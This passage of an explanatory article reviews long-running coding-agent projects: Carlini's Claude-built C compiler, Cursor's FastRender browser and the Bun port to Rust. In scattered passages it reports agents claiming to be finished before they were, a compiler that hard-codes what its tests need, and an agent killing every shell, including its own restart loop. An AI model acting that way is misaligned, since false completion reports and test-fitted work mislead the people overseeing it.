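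The first row concerns what Anthropic calls context anxiety, in which Sonnet 4.5 began to finish up prematurely as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window. Compaction did not fix this, because it continued the same conversation in shortened form, so the harness had to start a new agent with a clean window and a written handover. Opus 4.5, released two months later, mostly did not finish early, so restarts only added cost and delay.

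With Opus 4.6, the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without the division into features. It was building a music production program that runs in a browser, and the whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found serious gaps. Users could not drag clips along the timeline, and the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only for work at the limit of what the model can do alone. Each new model can do more alone, but a developer who wants to report a record-breaking run will usually be working close to that limit.

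There is less evidence on more recent models. AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, reports that Wu, of Anthropic's Claude Code team, said Claude Fable can now complete many of the team's feature requests in one attempt. These requests may be small jobs, and Wu gave no success rate. The Fermat proof was a much larger job and succeeded only after Anthropic changed the harness, which suggests that the harness still matters for work at that scale.

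Some jobs will stay with the harness however good the models become, because a model cannot start its own next turn after it has stopped, keep a file after its context window is gone, or recover from a crashed server. But better models can take over planning, staying on task and noticing their own mistakes, and according to Anthropic they have partly done so.

### Drift, early finishes and bad notes

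Agents can still drift from their goal. Anthropic's March post says that on more complex tasks the agent "still tends to go off the rails over time". Compaction can make this worse, because after several rounds the agent may be working from a summary of a summary of the user's request. A specification file that nobody rewrites, like the one in the Codex run, preserves the original wording, but it doesn't help with questions the specification didn't anticipate, and a day's work on a new application raises many.

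It has become harder for agents to claim too early that they have finished, but an evaluator can catch only the problems it can perceive. Claude cannot hear, so the evaluator of the music program could not tell whether a song sounded good. In the game maker, the evaluator still missed bugs in deeply nested features that it had not tried thoroughly, even after several rounds of tuning.

Errors in the notes may be the hardest to deal with, because the agent treats the notes as fact in every later session. Suppose that each handover preserves everything important 98% of the time, and that no one repairs what is lost. The chance that fifty handovers all succeed is then 0.98 to the power 50, or about 36%. Real agents repair some losses by running the program at the start of a session or rereading the code, so the true figure depends on how many errors they notice. No developer has published that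 number. Anthropic has since described a process it calls "dreaming", which helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes. Tests also help, but only with errors that make the program fail. If a note wrongly records that the user does not need offline access, the agent can build the wrong product and still pass every test.

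## How did sixteen agents write a C compiler in two weeks?

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can execute. GCC, a standard C compiler, has been in development since 1987. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written a new C compiler in two weeks, starting from an empty repository. Carlini, who works on Anthropic's safeguards team, designed the experiment to find the limit of what the company's models could do.

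Carlini asked for an optimising compiler, one that reworks programs so that they run faster. It had to be written in Rust, depend only on Rust's standard library, work with the same commands as GCC, produce instructions for several kinds of processor and compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. He had given this project to every model in the Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program.

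### Sixteen containers and one repository

Each agent ran in a restart loop of the kind Huntley popularised, with no stopping condition. A loop ended once, when an agent ran a command that closed every running shell, including the one restarting it.

Each agent had its own container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer. The agents shared one code repository outside the containers. An agent copied the repository into its container, changed the code there, merged in whatever the others had since added, and sent the result back. The agents often had to resolve conflicts between their changes themselves.

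Carlini used lock files to keep two agents from doing the same job. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a folder called "current_tasks". A file named "parse_if_statement.txt", for example, showed the others that an agent was already writing the code to read if-statements. Git, the version-control system behind the repository, rejects changes from an out-of-date copy, so if two agents claimed the same task at once, it rejected the slower one's claim. That agent then had to update its copy, saw the other agent's lock and picked a different task. When an agent finished a task, it deleted its lock.

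This simple method only stops agents from claiming the same task name, so two agents could still work on the same bug under different file names.

No agent assigned work or managed the project's overall goals, and the agents could communicate only through the repository. An agent starting a new session read the notes from earlier sessions, then usually worked on what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. An agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches.

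Carlini gave some agents standing jobs. One merged duplicate code, because the agents often wrote functions that already existed in the project. Another made the compiler faster, and a third worked on the speed of the programs it produced. Another reviewed the design as a Rust developer would and restructured the code, and one maintained the documentation.

### Tests written for agents

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback they gave the agents. The agents would work on whatever the tests measured, so he wanted the tests to be nearly perfect. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs with the new compiler, and added tests when he saw the agents making a new kind of mistake.

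He also adapted the test program to the agents' weaknesses. It printed a few lines at most and wrote the details to a file, to avoid filling the context window. Agents have no sense of time and could spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got a different sample but kept the same one between runs, so it could see whether its latest change had broken something. Sixteen independent 10% samples would together cover about 81% of the tests, so a fault could still go unnoticed for a while.

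Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) suggests how much depended on this feedback. The blog counted 351 source files and calculated that a model that gets each file right 99% of the time has a 2.9% chance of getting them all right. At 90% per file, the chance is practically zero. The calculation assumes a single attempt with no corrections. The agents had nearly 2,000 sessions to find and repair faulty files, but they could do so only where a test exposed the fault.

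### The Linux kernel and the GCC oracle

For most of the project, the work was easy to divide. The test suite contained hundreds of independent tests, so each agent could pick a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent took a different small open-source program, such as the database SQLite or the programming language Lua, and worked to get it to compile.

The agents could not divide the kernel in this way, because it either worked or failed as a whole. A single wrongly compiled file could make it fail. All sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini did not say how long they were stuck.

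He solved the problem by using GCC as an oracle, an existing program known to be correct. His new test harness compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler, then combined them into one kernel. If that kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its files correctly, and if it failed, the fault had to be in those files. The harness could then narrow down the fault by handing some of them back to GCC and building again.

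Suppose an agent's share is 64 files, one of which is faulty. The agent compiles 32 of them with GCC instead. If the new kernel works, the faulty file is among those 32; if not, it is among the others. Six such steps narrow the 64 files to one. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a blogger's test of the compiler, counted 2,844 C files in a standard kernel configuration, far more than in this example.

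Because GCC compiled the rest of the kernel, each agent saw only the faults in its own files, and all sixteen could work at once. But some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair. Binary search misses such a pair when the two files land in different halves. Finding these faults required delta debugging, which systematically tests combinations until it finds the smallest set that still fails.

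The harness needed a finished compiler that already did everything the new one was supposed to do and whose output could be mixed with the new compiler's file by file. Carlini himself also saw that the agents were stuck and worked out how to divide the job.

### What the numbers imply

Carlini reported the totals in the table's first column except the agent-hours, which are calculated as if all sixteen agents ran continuously for fourteen days. The other columns come from dividing those totals.

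| | Total | Per session | Per line of final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | just under $20,000 | about $10 | about 20 cents |
| Input tokens | 2 billion | 1 million | 20,000 |
| Output tokens | 140 million | 70,000 | 1,400 |
| Agent-hours | at most 5,376 | 2.7 | about 3 minutes |
| Lines of code | 100,000 | 50 | – |

The run lasted two weeks, but no single agent worked for anywhere near that long, and on these figures the average session lasted at most 2.7 hours.

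At roughly ten tokens per line, the finished compiler is about a million tokens long, less than 1% of the 140 million tokens the agents wrote. The rest was reasoning, commands, notes and code that later sessions replaced. Writing 140 million tokens at fifty tokens per second takes about 780 hours, a seventh of the 5,376 hours that sixteen agents have in two weeks. The agents presumably spent much of the remaining time waiting for builds and tests, unless some of them were idle for long stretches.

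Carlini said the run cost a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself, but he did not estimate how long a person would have needed.

### What Carlini did himself

Anthropic published the code with its full history. The introduction to Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler* contains the repository's only human-written paragraph, which says Opus 4.6 wrote all the other code and documentation. The paragraph also says a human wrote test cases but never worked with Claude interactively to debug the code or comment on its quality.

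Carlini nevertheless shaped the project at many points. He set the goal, wrote the agents' prompt and made some of the design decisions, such as having the compiler use an SSA intermediate representation. An intermediate representation is the form in which a compiler holds a program between reading and translating it. In SSA, each variable receives a value only once, which makes it easier to run many optimisations in sequence. He also built the loop and the containers, collected the tests, chose the specialised roles and wrote the GCC harness. Near the end, when the agents broke existing features almost every time they added a new one, he set up continuous integration, which tests every change automatically, to try to keep harmful changes out.

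Anthropic has not released the prompt, so it is harder to tell how much of the design it contained. Shape of Code guesses that the agents received a detailed specification of the interfaces between the compiler's parts. Carlini says he specified some aspects of the design but not how to implement them. The published history is compatible with either account, since the first major commit contained an almost complete basic architecture.

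### Results and limits

The compiler can build a version of Linux 6.9 that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. According to Carlini, it also compiles large programs such as the databases PostgreSQL and Redis, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" suite. It can compile and run the game Doom.

He acknowledged that the compiler cannot build Linux for x86 entirely by itself. An x86 computer starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux limits the code for this stage to 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this part. It compiles Linux for ARM and RISC-V without GCC.

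A compiler usually relies on an assembler, which turns its output into machine code, and a linker, which joins the pieces into one program. The agents started on both late in the project, and both tools were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration video. He found that programs built with the agents' compiler ran more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations off. He called the quality of the compiler's Rust code reasonable, but nowhere near an expert's.

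Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations but did not fully succeed, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking existing features. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities.

The agents kept working on the repository after he published his account. According to the repository's current introduction, the compiler uses its own assembler and linker by default, passes all 237 of PostgreSQL's regression tests and has built more than 150 other projects. But Claude wrote that text, and the one paragraph written by a human warns that the documentation may make false claims and that nobody has validated the code.

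### Chris Lattner's review

Two weeks after Carlini's post, Chris Lattner (2026) reviewed the compiler in *The Claude C Compiler*, based on its repository and history. Lattner created the C compiler Clang, Apple's programming language Swift, and LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components. He called the project real progress because the agents had kept the architecture coherent across a whole system instead of writing isolated functions. He compared the result to a competent textbook implementation, like one a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project.

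Lattner's criticism was that several design choices seemed aimed at passing tests. gu-log's *Swift Creator Chris Lattner Reviews Claude's C Compiler* (2026) lists among his examples that the code generator reprocesses its own assembly text instead of working from the intermediate representation, and that the compiler handles errors in its input programs badly. The most serious example is that the compiler does not parse the system's real header files, which declare the system functions that C programs use, and instead hard-codes what its tests need. Lattner took this as a sign that the compiler would not generalise well beyond its test suite.

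Lattner also found little that was new. The compiler uses concepts and even instruction names from LLVM, and in his view Claude had effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. But the term usually means that the programmers have never seen the original code, and Lattner is confident that the model's training data included both compilers. He finds it ridiculous to criticise the agents for learning from existing compilers, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. Still, this prior knowledge matters for judging how hard the project was, because textbooks and open-source projects had described compiler design for decades.

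### Independent tests

Outsiders found the compiler less dependable away from Carlini's set-up. Within hours of its release, a user reported that it could not compile the introduction's example, a program that prints a greeting, on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux. The compiler was looking for two header files in the wrong place.

Three days after Carlini's post, the blogger at harshanu.space tested the compiler on the kernel. All 2,844 of the kernel's C files compiled without an error, but the build then failed with about 40,000 linking errors, which he traced to faulty entries in the files the compiler had produced. He had let it use GCC only for the 16-bit code and for files already written in assembly language, so the failure fits Carlini's warning about the assembler and linker and does not contradict Carlini's claim that the kernel boots.

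SQLite compiled with the new compiler gave correct answers but took two hours and six minutes to run a benchmark that the GCC version finished in about ten seconds, even with GCC's optimisations off. A single query took nearly all of that time, and without it the new compiler's version would have been about ten times slower than GCC's. The blogger attributes the slow query to inefficient machine code repeated over a billion steps. But GCC's version answered the query in 0.047 seconds, far too fast for a billion steps, so the two versions probably ran it in different ways. If so, the new compiler changed SQLite's behaviour even though the answers were still correct.

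How fast the compiled code runs depends heavily on the program. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* tested a simulator of a simple theoretical computer, and the compiled program was 12% faster than GCC's unoptimised version and 2.76 times slower than its optimised one. Carlini's statement that the output is always worse than unoptimised GCC's is therefore too pessimistic for some programs. The optimisation settings have no effect because, according to the repository, the compiler runs the same steps at every level.

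The most informative test is in *Claude C Compiler* (Regehr, 2026). John Regehr's research group wrote Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs to catch miscompilations, where a compiler silently produces a program that does the wrong thing. An earlier user had reported that the agents' compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

Regehr ran YARPGen, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which repaired the compiler. One fault involved unsigned numbers, which cannot be negative. In C, minus eight as an unsigned 32-bit number wraps around to 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat it as an ordinary minus eight. After eleven such repairs, about 200,000 YARPGen tests run overnight found no more miscompilations, and neither did the same number of Csmith tests. With no failures in 200,000 tests, the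 true failure rate on programs of this kind is probably below one in 67,000.

This weakens Lattner's prediction but does not refute it. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the compiler was so specialised for its original tests that nobody could repair it, but eleven small changes were enough. However, his tools generate only a subset of C and do not test how the compiler handles the header files and unusual coding habits of real projects, where Lattner expected it to fail.

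Regehr considers the bugs superficial mistakes of the kind people make when they haven't read the C standard closely, and says a serious compiler would not have them. He wrote that for people who work on production compilers, this compiler "isn't even a useful prototype". He also thinks many programmers could not build one this capable in six months, or about a thousand working hours. That is a specialist's impression, and nobody has timed people on the task.

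### A cheaper compiler from another group

Anthropic does not appear to have reported how any model after Opus 4.6 did on the same project. The closest comparison comes from Huang, Liang and colleagues at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, who had agents write a different C compiler in Rust from an empty repository (*Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, 2026). The run used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, and took 123.4 hours and 1,019 sessions. It produced nearly 220,000 lines of Rust and cost $44.38, about 1/450 of what Carlini's project cost.

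Manager agents divided the work by folder and passed it to other agents, which could delegate further, up to five levels deep. An agent's changes entered the project only after tests and a review by the agent that had assigned the work. Of the 1,015 sessions whose history the researchers could reconstruct, 929 contributed changes that remained in the final version's history.

The two compilers have different abilities, so the difference in cost is weak evidence about which method is better. The Hong Kong compiler had to support only x86 processors, and the largest program it is reported to have compiled is SQLite, not the Linux kernel. It passed all 220 cases of one standard C test suite. On a fixed set of 100 Csmith programs, it first handled 61 correctly and miscompiled six. After repairs, it handled 93 correctly, and the other seven timed out under Clang as well.

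That is a weaker result than Regehr's, although both compilers ended with no miscompilations. The Hong Kong agents made repairs and were then scored on the same 100 programs, whereas Regehr's repaired compiler was tested on hundreds of thousands of new ones.

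## How was a web browser built in a week, and how well did it work?

In January 2026, a few weeks before Carlini described his compiler, Cursor, which makes a code editor built around AI, reported a project with far more agents. Its engineer Wilson Lin wrote in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had spent "close to a week" building a web browser from scratch and had written over a million lines of code. The browser, FastRender, is public, and its main part is a rendering engine, which turns a page's HTML (its contents) and CSS (its appearance) into a picture on the screen. A complete browser also needs a JavaScript engine to run the programs embedded in web pages.

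Lin told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), that he chose a browser because it is very ambitious but well specified, and anyone can see how well it works. He wanted to test the harness by having the agents build something large, and never meant people to use the browser.

### From one agent to two thousand

Lin began the browser as a personal project in November 2025. In his follow-up post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, he describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan and then repeatedly telling it to "keep going". The model wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the project, got stuck on details and reported success when it was far from finished. Lin then had it work out which jobs could run in parallel, and started an agent for each by hand. This was faster but not much better, because the agents could not communicate.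 He also switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2, which followed instructions more precisely. A single agent could now build a simple browser without JavaScript, but a complete one would have taken far too long. Lin wanted to know whether ten times the computing power would give ten times the useful work.

His first design for many agents gave them equal status. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it, and twenty agents slowed to the speed of two or three. Carlini used a separate lock file for each task, so his agents didn't have to wait for one shared lock.

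Lin then let agents read the file freely and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes because none of them was responsible for the whole browser.

Cursor next gave the agents different roles. A planner wrote a plan, a lead agent called the executor carried it out with the help of workers, and a judge decided whether another round was necessary. This coordinated the agents better, but every round lasted as long as its slowest worker, and the plan could not change during a round. Cursor then removed the planner and the judge and let the executor plan continuously. With so many jobs at once, the executor paused at random, stopped creating tasks, did the coding itself and claimed to be finished before it was.

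In the final design, a root planner is responsible for everything the user asked for and writes no code. It can hand part of the browser to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code, then sends the planner a report that includes any uncertainties and departures from the task. These reports let the planner respond to new problems even after its part seemed done.

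In January, Lin described a system of planners, workers and a judge. The judge ended each cycle and the next one started fresh, much as in Huntley's restart loop. Lin wrote that the system still needed these fresh starts to combat drift. According to the follow-up post, the judge was dropped before the final design. Lin did not date the changes, so it is unclear whether the agents had a judge during the week-long run.

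Cursor also removed an agent that checked and merged all the work, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it. The Hong Kong group kept a similar review step in its compiler project, which used far fewer agents.

Lin told Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the peak, with about 300 on each machine. People at Cursor had made the first division of the work, splitting the browser into several streams, such as CSS, each with its own instructions, harness and machine. What Cursor described as one run was therefore closer to seven parallel runs on the same code. Two thousand agents working for a full week would total 336,000 agent-hours, about sixty times the maximum for the C compiler, but the true figure is lower because 2,000 was the peak.

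Lin put the project's total at trillions of tokens but gave no cost. At the average price per token of Carlini's compiler, one trillion tokens would cost about $9 million, although Cursor used different models and may have paid much less for text that agents read repeatedly. Cursor's two posts do not include the instructions it gave the agents, the logs of the run, or the number of attempts it made.

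### One million lines or three million?

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, gave a larger figure than Lin's when he announced the browser on social media. He said it was three million lines, according to Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, a summary of a story in The Register. Three months later, *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) reported two more figures, one from Cursor's chief operating officer, Jordan Topoleski, and one for everything in the repository.

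| Figure from | Size | What it appears to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Lin, January | over 1 million lines in 1,000 files | code the agents wrote in the week-long run |
| Truell, January | 3 million lines in thousands of files | not stated |
| Willison, January | about 1.6 million lines of Rust | not stated |
| Topoleski, April | about 1.3 million lines | code the agents wrote in six days |
| Buntz, April | 3.16 million lines in 5,732 Rust files | the whole repository, including copied libraries, test data, agents' scratch folders and generated documentation |

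Truell's number is very close to the count for the whole repository, so he probably included the copied libraries and other extras. If so, between half and two thirds of his three million lines were not the browser's own code. The remaining differences may come from counting at different times, since agents kept working on the browser after the announcement.

None of these numbers measures how much the browser can do. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, called it "incredibly bloated" in comments that Briefly reproduced. He pointed out that Ladybird and Servo, two browser engines written by people, do much more with about a million lines each.

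Software Improvement Group graded FastRender with the code-grading software it sells. Buntz reports scores of 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the company has graded, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. The company also estimated that 3.16 million lines represent about 110 years of one programmer's work. That estimate should not count as the task length, because it depends on the number of lines and so counts copied and bloated code as work.

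### "From scratch"

Truell wrote that the rendering engine was "from-scratch in Rust" and listed its parts: HTML parsing, the CSS rules, layout, text shaping, painting and a custom virtual machine for JavaScript. FastRender used existing libraries for some of this work, including HarfBuzz to shape text, Skia to draw, and Taffy to calculate two of the main kinds of page layout. Critics also found Servo's HTML and CSS parsers among its dependencies.

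The browser had two JavaScript engines, a custom one and an existing one called QuickJS. Lin, replying to critics on Hacker News as wilsonzlin, explained that the custom engine was being developed in a copy of his own earlier JavaScript parser project. An agent had added QuickJS so that it would not have to wait for other agents to finish the custom engine, and planned to remove it later.

FastRender used some components of Mozilla's Servo engine, but Buntz's statement that the code uses Servo is too strong. Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer and one of FastRender's harshest critics, agreed that the agents had not just wired existing parts together or copied another engine.

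Agents chose almost all of these libraries themselves. Lin agreed with critics that some core parts of the engine should not have come from outside, and began removing them. He blamed his instructions, which told the agents to build a browser from scratch without specifying which libraries that ruled out. The agents apparently took "from scratch" to allow any library that helped. A human programmer might have asked what the phrase meant, but the harness gave agents no way to ask a person. Lin reports that listing the forbidden libraries in a later run fixed the problem.

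### "Uninterrupted"

Goldman's Fortune article *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026) reported that the agents had worked for a week with no human help. This appears to be true of the run itself, since Lin told Willison that once a run has started, people can stop it but can't prompt or redirect the agents.

Lin put the research project at about three weeks, not counting the earlier side project, and he changed the agents' instructions between runs as he saw the results. When he told agents to implement the web's official specifications, they spent their time on features that pages rarely use. They neglected speed until he demanded it explicitly and enforced time limits. He also had to add tools that limited how much memory a program could use, because agents did not always notice when their code wasted memory.

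The architecture of the browser's first version could not grow into a full browser, which Lin called a failure of his initial specification. He did not say how much code already existed when the week-long run began. The run probably did not start from an empty repository, because he described Taffy, which was still in the published code, as left over from the project's very early days.

The week is therefore the length of the project's longest run, and people learned from each run before starting another. Lin credited humans with the project's "taste, judgement, and direction".

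### Did it compile?

Two days after Cursor's post, the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the published code failed to compile, with 34 errors. None of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly either, and Cursor had not named a version that did. The developer noted that Cursor had never explicitly claimed that the browser worked, but had implied it with a video and phrases such as "meaningful progress".

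Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, replied that the build errors had since been resolved. He did not say whether agents or people had fixed them. By 19 January, the repository had instructions for building the browser, and Willison used them to build it on his Mac.

The errors resulted partly from the design. When Cursor required every commit to be correct, one small mistake stopped the whole system, because many agents abandoned their own tasks to fix it and got in one another's way. Cursor therefore let agents commit code that did not compile and relied on other agents to fix it soon afterward. Lin reported that the number of errors stayed small and steady.

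If agents keep introducing errors, a program can be broken nearly all the time even when they fix each one quickly. Suppose agents introduce 30 errors an hour and each lasts ten minutes. The code then contains five errors on average. If the errors arise independently, the chance of finding none at a given moment is e^−5, or about 0.7%. In the Willison interview, which Buntz quotes, Lin said the agents' code was "like 99% compilable", but a Rust program with even one compilation error does not build.

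The 100 broken commits are also too few to support embedding-shapes' inference that the browser had seemingly never been able to build. The history has nearly 30,000 commits, and at the peak rate of about 1,000 an hour, 100 commits represent six minutes of work. They do show that Cursor announced the browser without checking that outsiders could run the published version. Lin later wrote that such a system needs a separate branch where an agent regularly cleans up a snapshot for release.

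Tolerating errors also makes it harder for agents to check their work. Lin relied on the Rust compiler to catch mistakes and had agents compare screenshots with reference images of the correct page. An agent whose copy of the code does not build cannot take a screenshot, and it may be unable to tell its own errors from those of other agents.

### What the browser could do

Willison (2026) opened two pages in FastRender and described the results in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post named after Lin's. Google's home page looked mostly right, but its buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. On his own blog, a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once, and the browser garbled the name on the tab. Willison found the result very impressive and took the obvious glitches as evidence that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing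 engine.

During the interview a few days later, Lin used FastRender to load GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN. Willison judged all three usable, if a little slow. One of the agents had decided to disable JavaScript while others were still working on the engine for it, so the demonstration tested only how the browser displayed pages. Many modern sites need JavaScript for most of what they do.

Cursor's own staff described the browser modestly. Truell wrote that it "kind of works", and Jonas Nelle, a Cursor engineer, told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

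Terzian thought the browser had a flawed design as well as missing features. Buntz quotes him calling the code "a tangle of spaghetti" and "a uniquely bad design" that could never support a real web engine. Terzian gave an example on Hacker News, where he posts as polyglotfacto. A browser's central loop handles a page's work as a sequence of tasks, and after each task it must run any small follow-up jobs the task has created. The agents had written in their code that updating the screen is not a normal task. Terzian said the web standard defines it as one, with the same follow-up step, so the agents had based the loop on a misreading.

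The agents had the official standards in their repository and often cited them in comments, so the example shows that a written specification is a weak verifier. Unlike a test, it gives no error when an agent misreads it and writes the wrong code.

Terzian expects that unsupervised agents will never produce a working browser or any other complex software. He would have human experts design the architecture at every level and let agents add features that follow established patterns, with an expert reviewing each one. He thinks a judge agent can't replace a human who is responsible for part of the code. He also thinks a team working this way could be more productive than one without AI.

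Cursor's later run is some evidence to the contrary, because its agents recovered from a large change in design. Lin reports that they restructured the whole browser into many self-contained parts. The code was badly broken during the change, but the agents got it working again within a few days, and the new structure compiled much faster. Lin did not report an outside review of the new version, so it is unknown whether the design is any better by Terzian's standards.

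### One person and one agent

Annoyed by the publicity around FastRender, a developer called embedding-shape built a browser too. The Hacker News announcement, *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch in 20K LOC*, lists the rules: three days in total, no outside Rust libraries, and support for Windows, macOS and Linux's X11 display system. The browser could use libraries that come with the operating system, and it used them for images and text. It had about 20,000 lines of code, including about 14,000 for the engine and X11 support.

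The developer embedding-shape gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2, one file of project requirements and one file of general instructions, and let the Codex software manage the context window. The repository also contained web specifications and the shared tests that browser makers use. The developer told another commenter, hedgehog, that judging by the logs, the agent never looked at them.

Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that he opened his blog in this browser too. Everything was in the right place and the colour gradients looked good, but one image was missing. He found the code quite readable. He had believed a browser would take millions of lines of code and an elaborate system of agents, but concluded that a talented engineer with one agent could build a very solid basic renderer in three days.

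| | FastRender | One person, one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | about a week for the longest run, within a project of several weeks | three days |
| Agents | about 2,000 at the peak | 1 |
| Size | 1 to 1.6 million lines, without copied libraries | about 20,000 lines |
| Outside libraries | many | only those of the operating system |
| Human steering | between runs | during the work |

FastRender has about fifty to eighty times as much code as the small browser, but it had no visible advantage on the pages Willison tried. This comparison is rough because Willison tested only a few pages, and FastRender's agents were also working on many CSS features that simple pages never use. A fair comparison would need both browsers' scores on the shared web tests, but Cursor's two posts don't give one for FastRender. The small browser's developer also steered its agent throughout, whereas nobody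 could steer Cursor's agents during a run. The small browser is therefore evidence that a basic renderer doesn't need hundreds of agents, but not that one agent could have built it alone.

Lin reported that the number of tokens grew in proportion to the number of agents, "in a useful manner". But 2,000 agents can produce far more tokens and code than one agent without building a browser that displays pages much better.

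### Cursor's other long runs

Lin's January post describes two projects on Cursor's own products. In the first, agents replaced Solid with React, another library for building user interfaces, in Cursor's editor. The work took over three weeks, added 266,000 lines and deleted 193,000. It was passing Cursor's automatic tests and early checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. The migration took longer than the browser, and there was a better way to check the work because the existing editor showed how everything should behave. Nobody outside Cursor can inspect the result, and Lin did not say how many agents took part or how often people intervened.

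In the second project, one long-running agent rewrote a video renderer in Rust, making it 25 times faster, and added smooth zooming and panning that followed the mouse pointer. Lin did not say how long the agent worked. The renderer was the smallest of the three projects and the only one whose code Cursor had merged into a product when he wrote. The company expected to put it into production soon.

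## How was Bun moved from Zig to Rust in eleven days?

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a programming language in which programmers manage memory themselves. In May 2026 he used agents to translate the whole program into Rust, the language of Carlini's compiler and Cursor's browser. Nobody depended on those programs, but Bun had more than 22 million downloads a month, and its users would notice if the new version behaved differently.

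Sumner (2026) begins *Rewriting Bun in Rust* by disclosing that Anthropic acquired Bun in December 2025, that he and others on the Bun team work there, and that he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. Claude Code runs on Bun, and Anthropic used the port to advertise the Claude Code feature that coordinated the agents. Most of the figures therefore come from people with a stake in the port's success, although outsiders can inspect the code and run the finished program.

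### A translation that left little to design

Memory bugs kept turning up in Bun's Zig code. JavaScript releases memory automatically and Zig does not, so Bun's programmers had to work out which code should release each piece of memory, and when. Failing to release memory leaks it, and releasing it too early or twice can crash the program. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. Sumner had still ruled out a rewrite because he thought a small team would need a year to redo 535,496 lines of Zig (not counting comments), with no fixes or new features in the meantime. He set aside a week to see whether the new model could do it, and did not expect it to succeed.

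He made two decisions at the start. The agents would translate everything at once, because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. They would also follow the Zig so closely that the Rust looked like the output of an automatic converter, and the team could make it more natural later. The agents therefore had little to design, and every new file had an original to compare it with.

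Sumner then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide called PORTING.md. The guide is 600 lines long, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter article *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* One rule in the guide bans Rust's standard functions for files and networking, because Bun handles those itself.

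The hardest part of the translation was working out how long each reference to a piece of memory stays valid, called its lifetime. Rust's compiler needs this information, but the Zig code doesn't include it. Sumner had agents trace every field of every data structure through the code and propose a lifetime for it. Two other agents reviewed each proposal, and the results went into a table, LIFETIMES.tsv, for the translating agents to consult. More agents checked the guide and the table against each other, and Sumner read both himself. He tried the procedure on three of Bun's 1,448 Zig files before starting on the rest.

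### How a dynamic workflow divides and checks work

Sumner ran the port as about 50 dynamic workflows. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, a dynamic workflow is a short JavaScript program that Claude writes for one task. The program starts agents, collects their results and selects what to start next. In Cursor's browser project, a model acting as a planner made those choices. In a workflow, code keeps the list of files and works through it, so no agent has to remember which ones remain.

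The workflow program cannot read files or run commands, so its agents do both. By default, it runs at most 16 agents at once and 1,000 in total. The user can read the program before it starts and can pause or stop it, but cannot send it new instructions while it runs. To change its instructions, the user stops the workflow, has the program edited and starts it again.

Sumner's workflows mostly had one agent translate a file or fix a fault, two others review the result, and another apply their corrections. The reviewers were also Claude, but each worked in its own context window, and Sumner told them to assume that the code was wrong. In later reviews, they saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) recommends separate contexts to counter agents' bias towards their own work, which the separate evaluator in Anthropic's earlier harness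 also addressed.

One bug the reviewers caught was in the code that closes a connection to another program. Bun calls a library that closes the connection a moment later, using memory Bun has handed over. The translated code released that memory immediately, because Rust does this automatically when a variable goes out of scope. The library would then have used memory no longer reserved for it and released it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, and changing one line fixed it.

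Sumner says this was one of many bugs the reviewers found, but not how many they found or missed. The same model wrote and reviewed the code, so its reviews could miss bugs caused by its misunderstanding of Zig or Rust.

### From first draft to working program

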